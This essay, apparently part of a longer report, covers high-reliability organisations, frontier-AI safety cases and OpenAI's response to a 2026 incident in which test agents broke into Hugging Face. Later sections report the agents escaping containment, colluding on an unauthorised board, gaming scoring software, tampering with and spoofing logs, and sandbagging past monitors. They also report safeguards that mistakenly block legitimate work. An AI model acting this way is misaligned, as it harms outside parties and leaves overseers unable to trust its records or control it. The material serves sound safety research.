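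Robinson mainly proposes redundancy, meaning backups that prevent a single mistake from causing a disaster. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gives the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The airline has arranged things so that the plane is still safe. Dietterich's list omits redundancy, but an earlier list by Weick, as reported by Williams and Yampolskiy, includes it.

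There is no public information on whether a junior employee at OpenAI can stop a training run, as the sailor stopped the flying on the *Carl Vinson*. Carlucci and colleagues found no named person at the leading companies with the duty to pause a model when confidence in it falls. Mint reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The dismissals might make others reluctant to speak up, or they might be ordinary security enforcement, but the report doesn't include enough detail to tell.

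Robinson attributes the recent mistakes to "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". High-reliability researchers admire flexibility, but the flexible crews they studied worked under very strict shared safety rules. If Robinson is right, OpenAI's staff have the local freedom of an aircraft carrier's crew but lack the crew's shared discipline.

The incidents are documented, and OpenAI itself disclosed several of them. Only Robinson, a well-informed former employee, is cited here as blaming the company's culture for them. His comparison with nuclear plants and airports is an analogy, and nuclear power was also Perrow's main example of a technology that could not avoid accidents. Robinson is largely referring to the nuclear industry as it developed after Three Mile Island, when American utilities set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. He says other AI companies are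 much the same as OpenAI, but his inside knowledge is of OpenAI.

### Leveson's objection

Leveson, who offers STAMP as an alternative, doubts that the high-reliability findings carry over to new technology. In their paper on normal accidents and high-reliability organisations, she and her colleagues objected that the organisations in the Berkeley studies ran well-understood technology. Engineers had known for decades how aircraft land on ships, and a crew could become extremely good at the work because the hazards changed little from year to year.

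Leveson and her colleagues also applied her distinction between reliability and safety to whole organisations. The military units operating over Iraq each worked fairly smoothly by their own standards, yet American jets shot down American helicopters. Roberts had suggested calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. They replied that almost any organisation doing dangerous work would meet that definition.

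The high-reliability researchers had already partly answered these points. In Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld's account of reliability, people watch constantly for possible trouble and change their actions to suit the situation, rather than repeating the same ones. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the researchers had merely described good routines, but it helps less with harm that no single team is looking for, as in Iraq.

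The Berkeley group largely agreed with Leveson about the technology. La Porte thought a thorough understanding of the equipment was one of the conditions that made high reliability possible, and he called one of his papers *High Reliability Organizations: Unlikely, Demanding and At Risk*. He and Rochlin also told Perrow that they had never claimed such organisations were free of accidents. They had described some that did remarkably well, which is far from providing a method that any company could follow.

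AI companies also differ from aircraft carriers in who gets hurt. Sailors on a flight deck are among the first to die if someone leaves a tool there. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, the victim was another company. An AI developer could run its own computers almost perfectly and still release a product that harms people elsewhere, and it would have less reason than a carrier's crew to notice.

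### When the model changes every few months

The *Carl Vinson* entered service in 1982 and was still sailing more than 40 years later. Its crew changed constantly, so the Navy learned to train newcomers quickly, but the newcomers were learning to run the same ship. At OpenAI, both the staff and the systems are new. Robinson was among its longest-serving employees after three and a half years, according to The Straits Times. In that time he oversaw reports on 12 launches, or about one every three and a half months.

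Some high-reliability practices should still work when developers replace their models often. A rule that anyone can halt a run works with any model, as does a habit of reporting near misses. Knowledge of what normal operation looks like carries over much less well from one model to the next. An experienced controller on an aircraft carrier can tell that an approaching jet is slightly too low because they have watched thousands of landings. Someone monitoring coding agents may need months to develop a similar feel for their mistakes, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

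AI companies accumulate experience faster in one sense, because a popular model can do millions of tasks in a week, and a fault that appears once in a million tasks will show up almost at once. That helps only if somebody notices and understands the fault before the next release, and heavier use of the model does not make staff learn faster.

Barkett and colleagues want companies to treat earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof" and to produce fresh evidence of safety for each more capable model. That would address false assurance but would not restore the staff's lost familiarity. A company could preserve more of that familiarity by keeping each model in service longer, or by leaving the tools and procedures around a new model unchanged until people know how it behaves. Either would slow the company relative to its competitors. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for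 the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has backed him, which suggests that neither wants to slow down alone.

If models behave differently when people are watching, staff could work with one for years, know its test behaviour well, and still be wrong about what it would do unobserved. Robinson warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and might act differently in real use. The cables that stop a jet on an aircraft carrier, by contrast, hold no better during an inspection. Robinson therefore called for new science as well as expertise borrowed from other fields, so that models more capable than today's will make safe choices without being watched.

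## The safety case that a frontier model lacks dangerous cyber capability

David Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, which cannot legally operate in Britain without a safety case. Since 2024, researchers have tried to write safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In one of the most detailed, a developer would argue that its model is too poor at hacking to do serious harm.

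### From reactors to AI models

In 1957, a reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire and released radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. Britain tightened its regulation of nuclear sites in the following years. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965.

Companies in other dangerous industries mostly had to follow detailed design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because it did not push companies to assess the safety of their own systems as a whole. In 1988, fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. In 1992, regulations required safety cases for British offshore installations. Engineers now write them for military aircraft,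 railways, hospitals and self-driving cars, among other things.

The developer normally writes the safety case, somebody else reviews it, and a regulator or senior manager makes the decision.

Engineers often divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "this model cannot help a beginner attack a power station". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a set of test results. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

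*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two kinds of argument, decomposition and substitution. Engineers decompose a broad claim by splitting it into narrower ones and supporting each separately, which works only if the narrower claims cover everything in the broad one. They use substitution to replace a claim they can't test with a similar one they can. For example, they may test a model on hacking exercises because they can't let it attack a real power station. This works only if the exercises are similar enough to real attacks. Engineers write down each such condition as a further claim, and they list "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

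### Four reasons why a model might be safe

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) were among the first to work out what a developer could argue about the safety of an advanced AI system. They wanted developers to show that the chance of a catastrophe while a system is in use stays below some limit, such as 0.1%, where a catastrophe means something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. One of the four researchers was David Krueger, who had objected to the word "accident" a year earlier.

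They sorted the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrated them with a robber who might steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The robber is an infant.
- **Control:** the AI could not cause one given the restrictions and monitoring around it. The robber is in jail.
- **Trustworthiness:** the AI could cause one but reliably behaves well. The robber does not steal.
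- **Deference:** a trusted AI adviser judges that the AI is safe. The head of the security firm says the diamond is secure.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as their models improved. They thought inability was the easiest argument to make in 2024 and potentially a very strong one. But they expected it to stop working eventually, because a system that could do half of the paid mental work in a large economy would almost certainly have some dangerous abilities too.

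They modelled their procedure partly on FMEA, which can miss accidents in which no part fails. They partly addressed this weakness by adding a last step, in which developers look for harm that several AI systems could cause together.

Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explained how a safety case would fit with AI companies' existing safety frameworks. A framework is a company's general plan, which typically names dangerous abilities and the precautions each would require. A safety case concerns one model in one setting. In it, the company has to show that it followed its plan and that following the plan makes the model safe enough. If a framework allows the release of any model that scores below 50% on some test, the company has to explain why a model that scores 49% is safe.

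In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the acceptable risk at one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. Testing could not show that a model meets this limit, because by the rule of three it would take 30 million years of use without such an event. Later that year, Goemans and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, set no numerical limit in their cyber template. They explained that a number would suggest a rigour that nobody could yet achieve.

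### How the inability argument works

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template with researchers from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that became the AI Security Institute in 2025. They did not assess a real model. They showed which claims a developer would have to support, and what could make each of them false:

| Step | What the developer claims | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
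| Top claim | Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Several acceptable risks could add up to an unacceptable one |
| Kinds of attack | Neither familiar nor new kinds of attack pose unacceptable risk | A new kind of attack could do harm before anyone responds |
| Risk models | The model cannot help particular people carry out particular attacks | Some methods of attack are secret |
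| Proxy tasks | People using the model score too low on hacking exercises to be dangerous | Testers may pick exercises the model is bad at |
| Test results | The tests ran properly and the scores are correct | Mistakes in running or interpreting the tests |
| Full ability | The tests brought out everything the model can do | Attackers may have better tools, or the model may hide its ability |

A risk model consists of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The method is finding and exploiting software flaws, and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. The developer claims that the AI model would not make the attacker as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

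To test this, the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a person or a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Suppose that, out of 40 exercises, analysts with only an internet search solve 6 on average, analysts with the model solve 10, and apprentices solve 18. The developer can claim that the model does not raise analysts to the level of apprentices. This claim depends on whether the exercises resemble attacks on real infrastructure and whether study volunteers try as hard as criminals would.

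The comparison with the next level up is also quite lenient. If the model had raised the analysts' score from 6 to 17, they would have solved almost three times as many exercises but still scored below the apprentices. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for attackers who use AI to carry out more attacks without becoming more skilled.

They advise developers to test at least the easiest attacks that could do serious harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous with other attacks. This seems generally reasonable, but AI abilities are uneven, as Codex's were. An expert attacker might need help with only one slow step and get it from a model that was no use to a beginner, so a careful developer would also want tests with skilled attackers.

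Developers cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer monitor how its model is used, revise the safety case when something new appears, and be ready to take the model offline. This plan is a way to respond to harm and does not show that the model is incapable of causing it. It also fails for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take back the copies.

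All the risk models involve a human attacker. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that attacks by AI systems acting on their own were speculative, and left them for later work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker directing them.

### Whether the tests found everything the model could do

The weakest step is the last one in the table. A developer can show that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed once. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out (which researchers call "elicitation").

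Testers can try many prompts. They can give the model tools such as a web browser, or add scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan, run commands and check its own work. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of solved exercises. Goemans and colleagues recommend repeating this until more effort brings little improvement, and comparing the methods with the best published ones.

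Clymer and colleagues treat fine-tuning on human examples as the best available check, but list several ways it could miss a capability. The model might be able to solve the problem by a method the examples don't show. The training might go badly, or there might be too few examples. A very advanced model might resist the training. Goemans and colleagues add that a government might have a large private collection of software flaws to train on, which the testers would lack.

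Experiments give some reassurance. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Krueger and two other researchers trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability without the password. But the researchers had put the ability there themselves and could produce good examples of it. Testers who don't know what a model can do may not know what examples to give it.

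People also keep improving the tools around a model after its release. In the example with 40 exercises, new scaffolding that helped analysts solve 8 more would bring them level with the apprentices, even though the model had not changed. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a wide margin between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. They give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model so limited that any tool was unlikely to make it catastrophic. The argument is therefore weakest for models near the threshold, which are the models developers most need it for.

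A model might also do badly in a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing, even though they read its written reasoning. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so it doesn't show that Astra would do this on its own. Still, a developer with low scores from a similar model could no longer dismiss sandbagging as beyond the model's ability.

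### Why the argument no longer works for Astra

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability using the levels in its Preparedness Framework, its plan for managing severe risks. As of August 2026, it had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High", which is below the top level, "Critical". Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra but could not rule out Critical.

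A developer could no longer have argued that Astra lacked Critical ability, even though nobody had yet shown that the model had it. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to use the system, so an inability argument fails as soon as the developer can't rule the ability out.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish when a person gives it only a general goal.

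On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen answers to the benchmark during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. These flaws were disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's April knowledge cut-off. Astra again did much better than Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In other expert-led tests, it found a way to take over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a single file.

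OpenAI measured all this itself, and a company can gain from making its product look powerful. But these results show what Astra can do, so they avoid the main doubt about inability arguments, which is that the testers missed something. Anything they missed would mean Astra is even more capable than they thought.

The claim in the template had probably become false for the strongest models well before Astra. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model to complete tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. Its tasks did not exactly match the template. But a data analyst who can start an AI agent can use whatever the agent achieves by itself, so it would be very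 hard to defend the claim that such a model would not raise an analyst to the level of an apprentice.

OpenAI released Astra anyway and argued that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Other software looks for misuse and for unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI also gave both models extremely difficult hacking exercises, along with a tempting opportunity to attack the systems around the test instead. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

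In Clymer and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had moved on to control and trustworthiness arguments. These need different evidence, because the developer has to show that the safeguards work or that the model behaves well when nobody can stop it. Safeguards can also interfere with users' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A developer can still use an inability argument for a much weaker model, or for a dangerous activity that even a strong model does poorly.

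### Arguing from how a system was made

Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, think that researchers such as Clymer, Buhl and Goemans have borrowed the idea of a safety case but left out much of the method. They object to a developer training a model, testing it, finding nothing alarming and concluding that it is safe to release. Engineers, they argue, would not accept this reasoning for a jet engine. Aircraft are safe because engineers make decisions throughout design and development that reduce the chance of harm. Tests are only one part of that work, and getting through them without a crash would not be enough to show that an aircraft is safe.

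Developers would start the safety case before training and revise it until the model goes out of use. They would first identify the hazards, then remove those they could, reduce the risk from the rest and record the risk that remained. A named "risk owner" would decide whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

One of their examples is a model that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It learns the relevant facts from training data too extensive to clean completely. Developers can use people's ratings of its answers to train it to refuse requests for such help. That training is imperfect, so they can also teach it to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on ratings may also make the model more likely to flatter its users, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept this too. Unlike a list of test scores, the safety case records who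 made each decision and why.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports their view. It happened during a test, before any release, so a safety case for release would not have covered it. OpenAI has since begun writing safety cases for training.

Clymer and colleagues said that they were concentrating on release and that developers could adapt their approach to training. Goemans and colleagues also expected safety cases to become useful for decisions about training runs. Feakins and colleagues reply that separate cases for separate stages would hide how a decision at one stage affects the next. They also argue that a more capable and less transparent model needs a safer organisation around it, whereas they understand one paper from the institute as implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems.

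Hacking ability may be harder to deal with in this way than they suggest. Engineers prefer to remove a hazard, but a model that understands code well enough to repair a flaw can often work out how to exploit it. Removing that ability would probably make the model a much worse programming tool. For cyber risk, an argument covering the model's whole life might therefore still depend mostly on restrictions and monitoring.

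Arguing from design decisions is also harder when nobody knows exactly what they do. An engineer can calculate how much a thicker wall will strengthen a tank, but AI developers can seldom predict how much a change to the training data will reduce a dangerous ability, so they have to test the finished model. Feakins and colleagues diagram their own safety case, which covers development, release and what happens afterwards, but they take its evidence from existing research by various groups. They show how such an argument could look, not that any particular model is safe.

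They have a stronger point about one detail of the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues support the claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence of monitoring and emergency plans, but don't argue why these would be enough, although connecting claims to evidence is the main purpose of a safety case.

### How confident a reader should be

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who doubted that engineers could fully assure learned components, had raised broader concerns at a UK AI Safety Institute conference in November 2024. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they warned that AI developers were drawing the boundaries of their systems too narrowly. They also thought developers had not said clearly enough which risks were tolerable, and had no adequate theory for predicting how their models would behave.

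The cyber template has all three problems to some extent. It mostly covers a model's abilities rather than the people and software that would defend a power station. Goemans and colleagues leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable. They have no theory that connects scores on exercises with success in real attacks, and suggest experiments and expert judgement instead. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, later said that people should aim for "safe use of AI" more than "safe AI".

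Bloomfield and Rushby also want stricter arguments. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they propose that each step should be deductive, so that if the narrower claims are true, the broader one must be too. "The model failed our exercises, so it cannot help an attacker" is not deductive. It becomes deductive if the developer adds the claim that anyone the model could help would have done well in the exercises. The developer then has to find evidence for that claim, and a reviewer can check whether there is any.

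Goemans and colleagues include some claims of this kind but leave a few as assumptions. One assumption is that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important ways to miss an ability.

They also treat every claim as true or false, but suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead. Stephen Barrett, Simon Mylius and four colleagues tried this in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), applying Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyber misuse. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but thought that trying could improve the safety case.

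One reason for the difficulty is that a reviewer's confidence in each claim doesn't determine their confidence in the whole argument. Suppose the argument needs ten claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If no two of them can be false together, the chance is only 50%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 95%. The ten estimates alone are therefore consistent with an overall confidence anywhere from 50% to 95%.

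Barrett and colleagues also wanted others to be able to reproduce the estimates, so they had language models play a panel of experts who give estimates and revise them over several rounds. This makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but not necessarily more accurate, and the models may share the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that developers rank the defeaters and investigate the most important first. This seems more useful, because it doesn't require trusting the exact numbers.

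### Doubts about safety cases in general

Leveson objects to setting out to show that a system is safe. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation, she argued that people who do this will look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Clymer and colleagues, citing her, add that reviewers may not notice what an argument leaves out.

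Clymer and colleagues' remedy is for independent experts to write a "risk case" against the system, so that a regulator hears both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that the people who proposed risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. The ministry's decision doesn't show that the idea is bad, and giving independent experts ample funding to argue against the system seems a sensible answer to Leveson's worry.

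Engineers usually respond by looking for defeaters and recording them in the safety case. This helps when the authors want to find problems, but less when they list only the ones they can answer. Feakins and colleagues start with hazards, which is close to what Leveson recommends, so the disagreement on this point is smaller than it first appears.

The best-known failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The danger had been in the aircraft's design for decades, and BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case that should have found it.

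Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have prevented the deaths.

Engineers can take this as an argument for doing safety cases properly. Haddon-Cave wanted them to be shorter and easier to use, and wanted the people who operated the aircraft to be more involved in writing them. Feakins and colleagues call the kind of document he criticised "paper safety". They would make the safety case a record of ongoing risk management, with a log of hazards and somebody responsible for each. But if people blame every failure on a badly written safety case, no failure can count against the method. Practitioners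 mostly believe in safety cases, but so did many of the people who worked on the Nimrod. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether safety cases work, and that such evidence is hard to collect.

Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the password experiments, expects writing safety cases to have bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. A company that has to argue that its model is safe may start to believe its own argument, especially when a release depends on it.

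Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt is really criticising the kind of safety case that AI researchers have proposed, which a developer writes for a finished model. They may be right about the timing. A company that starts early will have spent less money and made fewer promises, so it can more easily change its plans. But it will still be writing about a product it wants to sell. An independent reviewer with the power to delay a release would probably do more to counter that conflict of interest than an earlier start.

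In the 2025 slides *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield offers a partial reply to both Haddon-Cave and Greenblatt by considering two explanations for good safety cases. People may write good ones despite struggling with them, or because the effort makes them understand the system. If the second explanation is right, a developer that had a language model write the safety case might get a clearer document but understand its own system less well.

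## OpenAI's safety cases for training after the Hugging Face incident

In late September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that its staff would write before training a model. Eleven weeks earlier, agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. When the guidelines came out, OpenAI had again stopped training its most capable models because one of them had reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline.

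### The attack and its causes

The agents attacked Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company had used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says no customer data was affected.

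The main events took place between 7 and 13 July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructed them in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

Two reports appeared on 26 August, a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI agents (page counts from Fortune, 2026).

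OpenAI concluded that the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security, and found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running during these tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. Yet OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the guardrails in its products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Uber had similarly tested a car in Tempe with the factory's emergency braking switched off.

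*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and Redwood, who concentrated on what the agents were trying to do. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported a simpler motive in July, which was to steal the test solutions.

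These explanations suggest different remedies. If the agents were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could move the answers somewhere safer. If they were trying to deceive the scoring software, they might do the same in any test that rewards a high score, so OpenAI would have to change what its training rewards.

### How the investigation compares with Tempe

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried out the outside investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they say that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They were not paid. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check OpenAI's understanding of what the models had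 done on its own network and on Hugging Face's.

The federal investigators in Tempe had a legal mandate and chose their own questions, but OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. The web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues lists the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, so they may have looked at some earlier material. But the behaviour had emerged in May. The outside investigators were therefore poorly placed to find out why OpenAI had not acted on the warning signs, and readers have to rely on the company's explanation.

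They studied only the agents' behaviour and reasoning, whereas the Tempe investigators also examined Uber's managers, its staffing and Arizona's regulators. OpenAI also wrote its own plan for preventing another attack, covering the security of its research systems, monitoring, alignment and incident response. In Tempe, an independent agency made the recommendations.

METR has asked for something closer to the way transport accidents are investigated. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review the investigations. Investigators would examine what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them.

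The Tempe investigators never had to consider whether the car had falsified its records. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed. An investigator who relied only on the transcripts could have reached the wrong conclusions about what the agents had done.

The outside report did come out quickly, about six weeks after the attack, whereas the Tempe investigation took more than a year and a half. An AI company may replace its models several times in that time, so a slower and more thorough investigation might produce advice about systems that nobody uses any more.

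### Whether "accident" is the right word

Willison called the break-in an "accidental attack". It was an accident in the engineers' sense and by the 2016 definition, because nobody at OpenAI intended it and it did harm. The agents' attempts to fool the scoring software closely resemble reward hacking, one of the original five problems.

Several people described the incident in similar terms. The columnist Parmy Olson, in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face*, wrote that the AI acted without malice and was pursuing the objective its researchers had set. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the incident to a new aircraft falling on bystanders during a test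 flight.

Adler's comparison with a falling aircraft captures the unfairness to Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. But unlike a falling aircraft, the agents looked for a way past the barriers around them. They pursued an aim for days, worked together and tried to alter the record of what they had done, and few people would call it an accident if 700 employees had behaved the same way.

The difference affects how engineers should calculate risk. Suppose a barrier has one chance in a thousand of failing each time something tests it. If equipment faults test it ten times a year, it will fail about once a century on average. If agents make 3,000 independent attempts to get past it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Agents that share what they learn from failed attempts could succeed much sooner.

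OpenAI had seen similar behaviour weeks before the attack, which is another reason not to call it an accident. Bruce Landsberg had refused to use that word for the Tempe crash because Uber could have predicted it. Cotra, giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

The incident seems to have been an accident in the sense that nobody at OpenAI intended it, though engineers do not use the word to excuse those responsible. But treating it as an accident is a poor guide to preventing another. Engineers who repair a faulty valve can expect the same fault to become rarer, whereas an agent that finds one route closed may look for another. Engineers therefore need to analyse such a model partly as a faulty product and partly as an intruder.

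### The September guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover how staff or customers use models.

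OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity. It was still working on a framework for safety cases and presented the guidelines as its current thinking.

The documents should cover three technical areas:

| Area | Practices OpenAI recommends |
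|---|---|
| Alignment training | Review training tasks, using both agents and people, and repair those that reward cheating; penalise attempts to exploit the test environment; track whether models recognise that they are in a test, with limits that block further progress |
| Containment | Protect both the sandbox and the systems that host it; have models from training runs attack these defences to find gaps; store transcripts so that nobody can alter them |
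| Monitoring | Watch live for known kinds of misbehaviour; send urgent alerts to someone on call; pause the run automatically if nobody responds in time |

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they act, and monitors read those steps for signs of misbehavior. One of the practices OpenAI recommends for alignment training is to hide these steps from the automated graders that decide a model's reward. Otherwise a model might learn to write reasoning that earns a high reward while continuing to cheat, and the monitors would lose much of their evidence.

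*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, gives the fullest account of how the company would make decisions. After a team completes its safety case, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews.

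If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would start a plan to pause every affected training run. After a serious incident, researchers would run experiments to find its origins in training. They might remove one part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears, or rerun the model many times to see how often it recurs. Investigators in Tempe had no comparable way to find out how the car's software came to mislabel Elaine Herzberg. OpenAI would publish its conclusions and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

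Some of this addresses gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found in June, when public documents did not name anyone with the duty to pause a model. The guidelines name several people who can stop a run.

### Four layers and three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, extends the approach to models in use. OpenAI describes four layers of protection: training the model to behave well (alignment), restricting what it can reach (sandboxing), blocking particular actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, and OpenAI relies on different layers at each stage:

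| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In sandboxes, with no live internet access during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Among staff, with wider access to the internet, Slack, code and company systems | Alignment, controls on the system and monitoring |
| External deployment | In products used by people and organisations outside the company | Alignment and controls on the system |

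IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes what staff can let a model reach, and this description shows how much depends on the first review. In research, OpenAI assumes that it cannot yet rely on alignment, so it restricts the model. It then has to judge from the model's behaviour under those restrictions how the model will behave with many of them removed. This resembles the problem of moving a vision system from a simulator to a real road, but is harder because the model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

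The layers may also share weaknesses. If a model learned to conceal its intentions, alignment training would have failed, and the monitors that read the model's reasoning would also have less evidence of unsafe behaviour. OpenAI is aware of this risk and measures "monitorability", which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes its plan to cheat in its reasoning is more monitorable than one that leaves the plan out.

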